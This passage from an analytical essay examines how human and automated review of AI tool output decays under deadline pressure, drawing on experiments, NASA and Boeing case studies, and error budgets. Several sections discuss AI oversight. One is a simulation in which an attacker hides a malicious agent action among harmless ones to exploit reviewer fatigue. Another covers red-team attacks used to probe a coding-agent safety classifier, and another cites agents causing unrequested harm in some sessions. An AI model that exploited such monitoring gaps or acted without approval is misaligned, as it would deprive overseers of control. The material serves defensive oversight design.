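OpenAI defended its exception for dangerous rivals by arguing that safeguards are less valuable when they prevent less harm. A company can abuse that argument, but it is generally sound. An operator who never relaxed a check would review a good tool as closely as the poor one it replaced, even though the check would now prevent less harm.

Tools do improve quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks by February 2026, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. A team that still reviewed every ten-minute task as closely as it had a year earlier would probably spend much of its time rereading correct code.

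Some checks even make the results worse. The break-even formula for p* counts the errors a reviewer catches, but not the correct outputs a reviewer spoils. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, and suppose that each such change does as much harm as an uncaught error. The check then pays only when

p × d × L > k + (1 − p) × f × L

If a reviewer catches 75% of a tool's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs, even a check that takes no time or money does more harm than good once the tool's error rate falls below about 2.6%.

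### When waiting costs more than error

Suppose that after an earthquake a hospital uses an AI tool to sort 1,000 injured people into those who need surgery at once and those who can wait. The tool puts 4% of them in the wrong group, and a quarter of those people die as a result. A doctor who checked every decision would correct 75% of the errors and introduce no new ones, but would slow the queue enough to raise everyone's risk of death by 1.5 percentage points.

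| | Tool is wrong 4% of the time | Tool is wrong 12% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the check | 10 | 30 |
| Deaths with the check | 17.5 | 22.5 |

At an error rate of 4%, skipping the check saves 7.5 lives on average. The break-even error rate is 0.015 / (0.75 × 0.25), or 8%, so the hospital is right to accept the tool's 4% error rate.

But the hospital may have measured that 4% on ordinary emergency patients, and the tool may be wrong about 12% of earthquake victims. In that case, skipping the check would lead to 7.5 more deaths than doing it. A small test might not have given any warning, because four errors in 100 patients are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 10%, and the break-even point falls within that range.

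Even a hospital that knew the tool's true error rate could choose badly if its records left out some of the deaths. Suppose it sends many patients to other towns, so its records include every death from delay but only a fifth of the deaths from wrong sorting. From those records, it would calculate a break-even error rate of 40%. If the tool is wrong 12% of the time, the hospital would believe that dropping the check had saved 10.5 lives.

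### Too strict with machines

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done, based on their applications, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to be paid based on a person's forecasts, usually their own, or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw how the model, the person or both had done in practice rounds.

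The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four, this held even for people who had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in that person.

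These participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

More recent studies suggest that people are less stubborn than this with newer tools. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a generative AI tool for making diagrams and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People sensibly used the tool less when they saw more errors. They did not react significantly more strongly to failures on easy tasks than on hard ones.

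*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* likewise found that the aversion disappears as the AI's errors get smaller or the human's get larger. But the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that one AI system's error makes people doubt other AI systems more than one person's comparable error makes them doubt other people. *When it really matters* (2026) reports that people become less willing to use a recognisably better algorithm when a decision is especially important, which is when refusing it does the most harm.

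In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people do not generally distrust algorithms or defer to them.

Some operators now ask one AI model to judge another's work, and models may have the opposite bias. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when shown how both had performed and asked to bet on one, the models disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had done worse. The models included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

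### How safe should a self-driving car be?

A 2018 survey in *Risk Analysis* found that the public would not accept self-driving cars unless they were about four to five times as safe as human drivers (Security Magazine, 2018). Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018) put the demand at 75% fewer traffic deaths or better, with 75% fewer being equivalent to four times as safe. In a Gallup poll, 58% of Americans thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated vehicles, and 19% chose all or mostly driverless ones.

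Such a demand could lead to many deaths. *Society Won't Accept Driverless Cars Without A Serious Safety Net* cites a federal count of 39,254 deaths in US car crashes in 2024. Replacing all cars with ones only twice as safe as human drivers would prevent about 19,600 deaths a year, but the public's standard would keep those safer cars off the road.

There are some good reasons to want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver. A sober, careful driver may already be twice as safe as average, and would gain no safety from a car that only matched the average. But many people who believe they are this safe are probably wrong. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) list illusory superiority, the tendency to overrate oneself, among the topics of *How safe is safe enough?*, their paper on extreme safety demands.

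A large safety margin also protects people from bad estimates. If a developer believes its car is four times as safe as a human driver but has underestimated the car's crash rate by a factor of three, the car is still safer than the human. The hospital in the earthquake example underestimated its tool's error rate by the same factor, and its margin was too small to make up for the mistake. So requiring a car to be four times as safe as a human driver is reasonable while its crash rate is still in doubt, but hard to defend once the rate is well established.

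### Do standards rise as errors become rare?

People who get used to good work might raise their standards without deciding to. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a similar effect in seven experiments. In one, students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer, and the students began to call some purple dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to be consistent.

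The same thing happened with less trivial judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If this carries over to AI tools, a reviewer who stops seeing serious errors would probably start objecting to minor ones. The effect also worked in reverse, with people calling fewer dots blue when blue dots became more common. A team that switched to a faster but worse tool to meet a deadline might therefore come to see mediocre output as acceptable, even if nobody chose to lower the standard.

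Later work suggests that whether people widen or narrow a category depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task. Without feedback, people again widened their idea of blue. When told after each answer whether they were right, they narrowed it and missed more blue dots. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found a similar split when people searched for a letter among others.

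Other attempts to find the effect have failed. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells. Neither group's criterion shifted significantly without feedback. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a researcher wrote that he had reproduced the original dot result but that his student had failed to replicate it with online participants.

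None of these experiments involved people reviewing an AI tool's output. Even if the effect is real, it probably gives operators little protection. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe point to earlier work in which people became more lenient without any feedback, because they knew targets were rare. Most operators who buy a good tool know its errors are rare. And in Cox's experiment without feedback, people raised more false alarms when targets were rare but did not reliably miss fewer of them. Reviewers may flag more correct outputs and still miss the same share of serious errors.

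### Did the operator learn, or drift?

An operator can nearly always give a reason for relaxing a standard, as NASA's engineers did for each new limit on O-ring damage. Barkett and colleagues propose looking instead at when a company revises its safety policies. If the revisions tend to follow new safety information, such as a test result or an accident, that suggests learning, whereas a tendency to follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, suggests normalization of deviance. By this test, the monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in look like learning.

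Barkett and colleagues also expect that normalization will make policies more permissive, while learning will qualify or strengthen their thresholds. This second prediction is less useful because a company can also learn that a rule is stricter than necessary.

The timing test is hard to use in practice because competitive events are so common in AI. If rivals make about one major release a month, at random times, then 63% of all dates fall within 30 days after a release. Four revisions would all fall in those windows by chance about 15% of the time. A rival's release can also be relevant to safety, since it may change how much harm a company's own safeguards can prevent. Barkett and colleagues call the test only a partial way to tell the two apart, and have not yet run it.

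Most operators don't publish their policies, but their internal records may show whether they measured the error rate before the change, wrote down the new threshold, would have made the same decision without the deadline, and returned to the old standard when the pressure ended.

Suppose an accounting firm prepares tax returns with an AI tool, and a reviewer reads each one before it goes out. In February the firm thoroughly rechecks 150 of the returns and finds errors in three, or 2%. In late March, with a backlog and three weeks left before the filing deadline, the managing partner writes a memo that lets simple returns go out unread, and the memo is still in force in October.

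An uncaught error costs $2,000, and a reviewer catches 75% of errors. A review costs $15 in a quiet month but $60 in late March, when it delays other returns. Reviewing therefore breaks even at an AI error rate of 1% for most of the year and 4% before the deadline.

The firm measured the error rate first, and 2% is low enough to justify skipping reviews in March. However, three errors in 150 returns are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 5.7%. Early filers' returns may also differ from late filers' returns.

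It also recorded the change in a memo, so anyone can see when it happened and which returns it covers. But the memo does not show how carefully reviewers read the returns they still check, and it sets no error rate at which full review would resume.

The firm had known the February result for weeks and acted only when the backlog grew, so the partner probably would not have made this decision without the deadline. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer, though, because nobody can observe what would have happened in a calm March. Answering "no" also would not prove drift, since the deadline really did leave less time for reviews.

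The strongest sign of drift is that the firm did not restore its old standard after the deadline. The break-even rate fell back to 1%, while the firm's best estimate of the error rate was still 2%. Each unread return now costs the firm $15 more on average than a reviewed one. Six months without client complaints is weak evidence that the partners can trust the tool, because a tax authority can take a year or more to question a return. If the partners had rechecked 300 of the unread returns in May and found no errors, they would have had good reason to keep the memo.

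## How can review be designed so that scrutiny does not fade?

The accounting firm's calculation assumed that its reviewers caught 75% of errors. Few organisations could justify such a figure, because reviewers seldom hear about the errors they miss. Without a reliable catch rate, a firm can't calculate when a check is worth doing or notice that a deadline has made it less effective. The most direct way to measure the rate is to plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

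### Planting known errors

Many airports do this with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the share of bags with an inserted picture at 1% to 4%. When a screener spots one, the screen immediately shows that it was a test.

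Planted errors may also improve detection, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If five of 1,000 AI outputs contain an error, adding 30 faulty outputs raises the share with errors from 0.5% to about 3.4%.

The fourth experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with 81 students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. The students found 74.4% of the real targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones, and 68.7% without them. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students were not just reporting more targets. But in an earlier experiment, where students searched for two different letters and the researchers planted only one, detection of the other did not improve. If a law firm plants only false citations, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing a missing clause.

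The evidence from airports is harder to judge. The same paper cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are secret. Buser did obtain four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle through real prohibited items. They caught about 80% of those items and a larger share of the planted images, so a score based on planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Buser also cites a finding that a third of the planted images look unrealistic, which may let screeners learn to spot the fakes.

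Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. In Buser's data, about 100 per screener were enough to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with acceptable reliability. A reviewer who checks 50 AI outputs a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would need more than three months to see 100 planted errors. If that reviewer caught 80 of them, the true catch rate could be from about 71% to 87%. A lapse during a three-week rush would not show up in one person's results, though it might in the pooled results of a large team.

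A manager who is behind schedule may also postpone the tests until a quieter month, when reviewers will probably do better. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends testing under the normal workload. One of its methods is to have people judge some past cases with ample time, then slip the same cases into the ordinary work. If reviewers catch 90% of the faults with ample time but 60% at working speed, they miss four times as many in ordinary work.

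### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

People who expect to explain a decision may check it more carefully so that they have reasons ready. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested this with a simulated flight task. In *Automation*, they first measured how people behaved without that expectation. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events.

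The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the instruments contradicting it were always accurate. Students with the aid still handled more events correctly overall than students without it (89 against 84).

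Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people who felt accountable were less prone to this bias. In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that varied what participants were accountable for. Automation bias fell among those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

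Accountability has had less effect on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues added airline-style demands for accountability to a flight simulation, but pilots did not perform significantly better, perhaps because the experiment added little to the accountability they already have in their jobs. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which reminding people that they were responsible for a hiring decision did not reduce automation bias either. Showing them a candidate's ratings on several factors, instead of one overall score, helped.

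Reminding reviewers that they are responsible is less effective than scheduling a time for them to explain their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. Under production pressure, reviewers often know who the audience is and that this person wants the work released. They may also have to answer for a growing queue that everyone can see, while the errors they miss stay hidden for months.

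A firm could counter fading scrutiny by announcing that someone outside the project will pick a few approvals at random each week and ask the reviewer to explain them. It's unclear how long the benefit would last. Wilkins notes that most experiments were short and had an authority figure in the room.

### Breaks, rotation and pace

European rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a ten-minute break or rotate to another task, such as searching bags by hand. Buser tested whether the limit keeps screeners accurate by having 71 professionals examine images for an hour, either continuously or with a break every 20 minutes. The breaks had no effect on detection, although screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

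Buser then followed screeners at an airport for four months. One group could work for up to an hour and averaged about 35 minutes. Their detection of planted images fell over a session when they screened many images per minute, but held steady at a low or average pace. These results may understate the effect of fatigue, because the screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the longest sessions probably came from people who still felt fresh.

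An earlier study that Buser cites found the same pattern at another airport. Detection fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only among screeners handling more than 5.4 images per minute.

If these findings apply to people who review AI output, a manager could follow a rotation schedule exactly and still wear out the reviewers by giving them more to do in each shift. Limiting outputs per hour would address the problem more directly. That limit would also be harder to keep in a rush, because it delays every output in the queue, while a break takes only a few minutes.

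### Signs that checking has faded

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose several signs that an organisation could track in its own records, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have become quicker with practice |
| Reviewers disagree with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
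| Reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work | Better tools make complex work easier to inspect |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | The agent now supplies it without being asked |

Buser's field study shows that the first two signs can mislead. As a session went on, screeners at every pace spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search. A manager relying on those figures would have suspected fading attention in every group, but the planted images showed that detection had fallen only at the fast pace. The signs are therefore more useful for deciding where to plant errors than for judging whether scrutiny has declined.

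People can also manipulate these measures. If a firm rewards long reviews, a reviewer can leave a document open during lunch. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

They argue that breaks, rotation, planted errors, audits and the separation of roles keep working after a reviewer's judgement has declined, because none of them relies on that judgement at the moment of approval. A reminder to think critically is least useful to a reviewer who is too tired to do so. Separating roles means that the reviewer gains nothing from an approval, so a sales team with a quarterly target, for example, would not sign off contracts drafted by an AI tool.

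The argument is sensible, but these safeguards depend on whoever schedules the breaks and acts on the audits, and a deadline may affect that person's judgement too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break or retraining. In a busy week, a manager might record the miss but let the reviewer keep working.

They also have not tested the package as a whole. Their paper draws mainly on research into older kinds of automation, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

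### More output than people can review

Reid and colleagues use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. Reviewers start approving by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it.

Suppose a team can carefully review 100 pull requests a day and its agents produce 120. After 20 working days, 400 are waiting, which is four days' work. The team can stop the queue from growing by spending a sixth less time on each review. If the agents then produce 200 a day, the team has to cut each review to half its original length to keep up. This can happen without anyone deciding that the shorter review is good enough, because the queue keeps growing until reviewers work at that speed.

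*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality whenever the volume of submissions persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, if submitters can increase their output with little effort and reviewers bear the blame for errors. To show how quickly volume can grow, it cites an analysis of more than two million scientific preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background.

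Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload that each reviewer can sustain at each level of risk. When work exceeds that maximum, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The limit forces managers to choose openly between delay and extra staff. Without it, reviewers would quietly cope with the shortage by reading less. The limit is also hardest to bear when work is most urgent, which is when managers will most want to suspend it.

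The choice of tool also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could have ended up with about a third more work to review.

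### Fewer and weightier decisions

Another way to stay within capacity is to ask people about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a program that scores an agent's actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, C. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

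r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of reviews so far. Turan ran this on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With C = 50, the safest policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. Sending everything let through 39%. With C = 25, the best policy sent 64% and let through 42%, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything.

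An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. Under a policy that sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Turan stresses that these results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured in people reviewing agents. The simulated reviewer also never rests. If a break restored full attention after every 50 reviews, sending every action for review would be the safest policy, because a fresh reviewer in this model catches every dangerous action. So the case for requesting fewer reviews is strongest where people can't rest between decisions, which is likely when they are rushed.

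Claude Code users seem to give larger decisions more thought, since they reject a far larger share of its plans than of its individual actions. But a reviewer who approves a plan has not checked what the agent does next. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of its later actions. A reviewer who approves a plan to "clean up old files" still has to find out which files the agent deleted.

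If only risky actions need approval, urgency can also give a team a reason to classify more actions as routine. Reviewers would then see fewer requests and might handle those very well, while more of the dangerous actions went unreviewed.

### Letting a classifier approve

A program does not tire, which makes it an attractive replacement for routine human approval. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked many more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

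Even if users had not chosen their own mode, these figures would not show that the classifier more than halved the risk. They are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 classifier sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Longer unattended sessions might well set off more false alarms. The bias could also run the other way, in which case the classifier reduced the risk by more than the figures suggest. To find out, Anthropic would need to report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode and check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

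An outside test gives better evidence that the classifier can improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but Apollo had kept others hidden. On the hidden attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had missed 12% of the hidden attacks, the stronger one would miss just under 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither rate predicts what share of attacks the classifier misses in ordinary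 use.

People remain responsible for some of the hardest cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and Claude cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may not have looked at the session for hours. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The classifier also moves review work to a later stage. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. If every engineer did this, the company would have far fewer permission requests and many more finished changes to review.

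Someone also has to decide how cautious the classifier should be. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology firm with 550 employees, teams that work on core intellectual property learned to adjust how permissive the classifier is. There is no neutral setting. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in different roles, and it rated 87 safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as a "cautious" one.

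Under a deadline, the error threshold may therefore loosen through one change to a setting instead of hundreds of hurried approvals. Like a standing approval rule, the change leaves a record. But it applies to every session at once, and the manager facing the deadline can make it alone unless someone else has the authority to refuse it.

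## Which institutions can hold a standard against pressure?

When judging an arrangement for protecting a standard, it helps to ask who can stop the work and whether that person is also responsible for the deadline. People responsible for the deadline feel the consequences of every delay, so their k in the break-even formula is high and they tolerate more error.

Suppose a project manager under pressure would approve 60% of unsafe releases, and a reviewer deciding alone would approve 20%. If a release needs both approvals and the two judge independently, 12% of unsafe releases get through. If the reviewer reports to the manager and always follows the manager's decision, 60% get through, although the records show two signatures in both cases.

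Independence can also go too far. A reviewer who is blamed for errors but never for delays has a k close to zero, and will demand checks that do more harm than good. In the earthquake example, such a reviewer would have insisted on checking every patient, and 7.5 more lives would have been lost. So an organisation also needs someone who is accountable for losses from both errors and delays, and who can settle disputes between the two.

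### A technical authority for the shuttle

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and hold sole power to grant waivers. The aviation journalist Warwick quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

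The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, because a programme can meet a standard by changing its definitions. For example, staff at the launch site had been calling some of the loose objects they found "processing debris". The Board called such definitions "statistically deceptive" and told NASA to return to the industry's usual definition.

The Board also recommended that NASA keep enough spare wing panels that nobody would have to choose between using a doubtful panel and launching late. This would have reduced the pressure itself. Spare parts lower k, which makes caution easier no matter who is in charge.

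The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, since the Challenger inquiry had criticised the earlier one for lacking independence and authority. The Board found only the "vestiges" of a once robust programme, which gave it reason to doubt that good intentions would last. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, told a hearing that NASA should not rely on top managers to step in once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", SpaceNews reported.

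Officers from the US Navy also testified, because the Board had suggested their safety programmes as models. One of these, SUBSAFE, has an unusually good record. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, ending with the Thresher, which sank with 129 people aboard. It then created SUBSAFE to certify the systems that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. A programme manager acting alone cannot waive its technical requirements. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the earlier rate of one every three years, it would have lost about 20. Submarines have improved greatly since 1963, so SUBSAFE cannot explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it.

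### What NASA did with the idea

NASA first gave the new authority to selected engineers, called warrant holders. They had separate funding, did not report to programme managers, and had equal authority on questions of human safety. The task group that reviewed NASA's return to flight judged, in a status report posted on SpaceRef, that this arrangement met the intent of the Board's recommendations. Soon afterwards a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments.

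NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain how the revised system worked in about 2008. Technical authorities still had separate funding, and engineering managers signed their appraisals. If a project asked for a waiver from an agency-wide requirement and the authority refused, the project could accept the refusal, withdraw the request or appeal. An appeal went up both chains of command and could end with the administrator, who was responsible for both safety and schedule.

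The rules protected the minimum standard but not any extra margin. Suppose NASA required a tank to have a safety factor of 1.5, and a project chose 2 because the technology was new. The project could later drop to 1.5 on its own, but it needed the authority's approval to go lower.

On decisions that did not involve a waiver, a technical authority could only dissent. NASA's answer to whether a project could proceed over such a dissent was "In general, yes", although the project had to inform higher managers and should settle the dispute first if possible. Technical authorities could therefore refuse to relax a requirement, but they usually could not stop the work.

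The shuttle's 22 safe flights after the loss of Columbia are weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had a 68% chance of completing the next 22 without a loss.

### The pressure to launch Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, although thrusters had failed on both of its uncrewed test flights. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward.

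The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some of the people involved told NASA's investigators they felt NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal 38 years earlier. Witnesses also believed that programme managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public.

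NASA admitted that its goal of having two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Its rules called for technical authorities on all space flight programmes, so formal independence was evidently not enough to prevent this. One reason may be that NASA knew too little about Starliner. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that "limited-touch" management had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. Reviewers who cannot get the data have little basis for challenging a manager's optimism.

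Yet NASA did refuse in the end to fly the crew home on Starliner. It brought the spacecraft back empty, and the astronauts returned months later on a SpaceX capsule. On the way down another of Starliner's thrusters failed, leaving no backup for one axis of control. NASA could refuse because it had a second spacecraft, so the two-company policy that created pressure to launch also made it easier to keep the crew off Starliner.

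An outside panel of experts advises NASA on safety and is not responsible for meeting launch dates. It can embarrass the agency but has no power to stop a launch. According to NASA, the panel's 2025 report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported in October that the panel would recommend re-examining the plans for a Moon landing.

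### When the manufacturer does the regulator's work

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having a design checked by people who work for the company that needs to sell it. Barkett and colleagues trace its problems to competition with Airbus, which had announced an updated A320. Boeing modified the 737 because a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. If the US aviation regulator, the FAA, certified the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training.

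The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing originally meant it to act only in rare situations. During development, the company gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and 346 people died.

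Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the safety analysis. Of the authorised employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% had perceived undue pressure, according to the final report of a congressional investigation (2020). These employees could object to a design, but Boeing paid their salaries and was responsible for meeting the deadline.

There is a good argument for delegating such work, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than a regulator can, and the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Keeping the work inside the FAA would not have been enough either, because FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. In 2020 Congress made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with the authorised employees and required the FAA to approve new ones. Both changes give the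 employees more protection, but the manufacturer still employs them.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An organisation can also decide, before anyone is in a hurry, when it will stop. Teams that run online services often do this with an *error budget*. A target of 99.9% availability allows a service to be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can keep releasing new features until the service has used up those minutes, and then releases stop until it is back within its target.

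Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes a sample error budget policy that still permits security fixes and the most urgent repairs during a release freeze. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do next, the chief technology officer decides. That executive is probably responsible for product launches as well as reliability, so the budget holds only if the executive is willing to lose a launch. But anyone who wants an exception has to ask for it openly, and an outage early in the month gives developers their own reason to be careful for the rest of the month.

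An error budget is harder to apply to an AI tool's output than to downtime. Monitoring software can record downtime automatically, but someone usually has to check an output to discover that it is wrong. A team that checked less would find fewer errors, so its budget would seem to last longer. To prevent this, someone outside the team should check a random sample of fixed size.

Suppose a firm tolerates an error rate of 1%. Each month an outside reviewer checks 300 random outputs, and the firm stops using unreviewed output if six or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, the sample will reach that limit by chance in about 8% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the sample will reach it in about 89% of months. The firm can choose a different limit, but it should do so before it sees the sample.

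Most accounts of error budgets come from companies that use them, and these accounts do not compare similar teams with and without a budget. A budget could plausibly protect a standard under pressure, but the evidence is mainly anecdotal.

Companies can also set conditions in advance by releasing a product to a few users before everyone else. Barkett and colleagues argue that this protects AI users only if each expansion requires positive evidence of safety. If a company expands the release unless someone proves there is a problem, it puts the burden of proof on the people raising concerns, as NASA did before Challenger's last launch. Barkett and colleagues also want the power to halt a release to be independent of the power to approve it.

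The difference between the two rules can be large. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, and a company first releases its product to 1,000 people. There is a 90% chance that none of them will be harmed, so a company that expands by default will probably go ahead. To show with 95% confidence that the product harms fewer than one user in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 users with no cases of harm, and would have to be sure it would notice any. Tests designed to provoke the fault might give the answer sooner.

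Barkett and colleagues add that managers should have to answer safety objections in writing. When OpenAI's testers felt the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off, such a rule would have required someone to explain why their unease did not matter. Nobody has yet tested whether these proposals change what AI companies release.

### Reports without blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but airlines had no common system for passing on such warnings.

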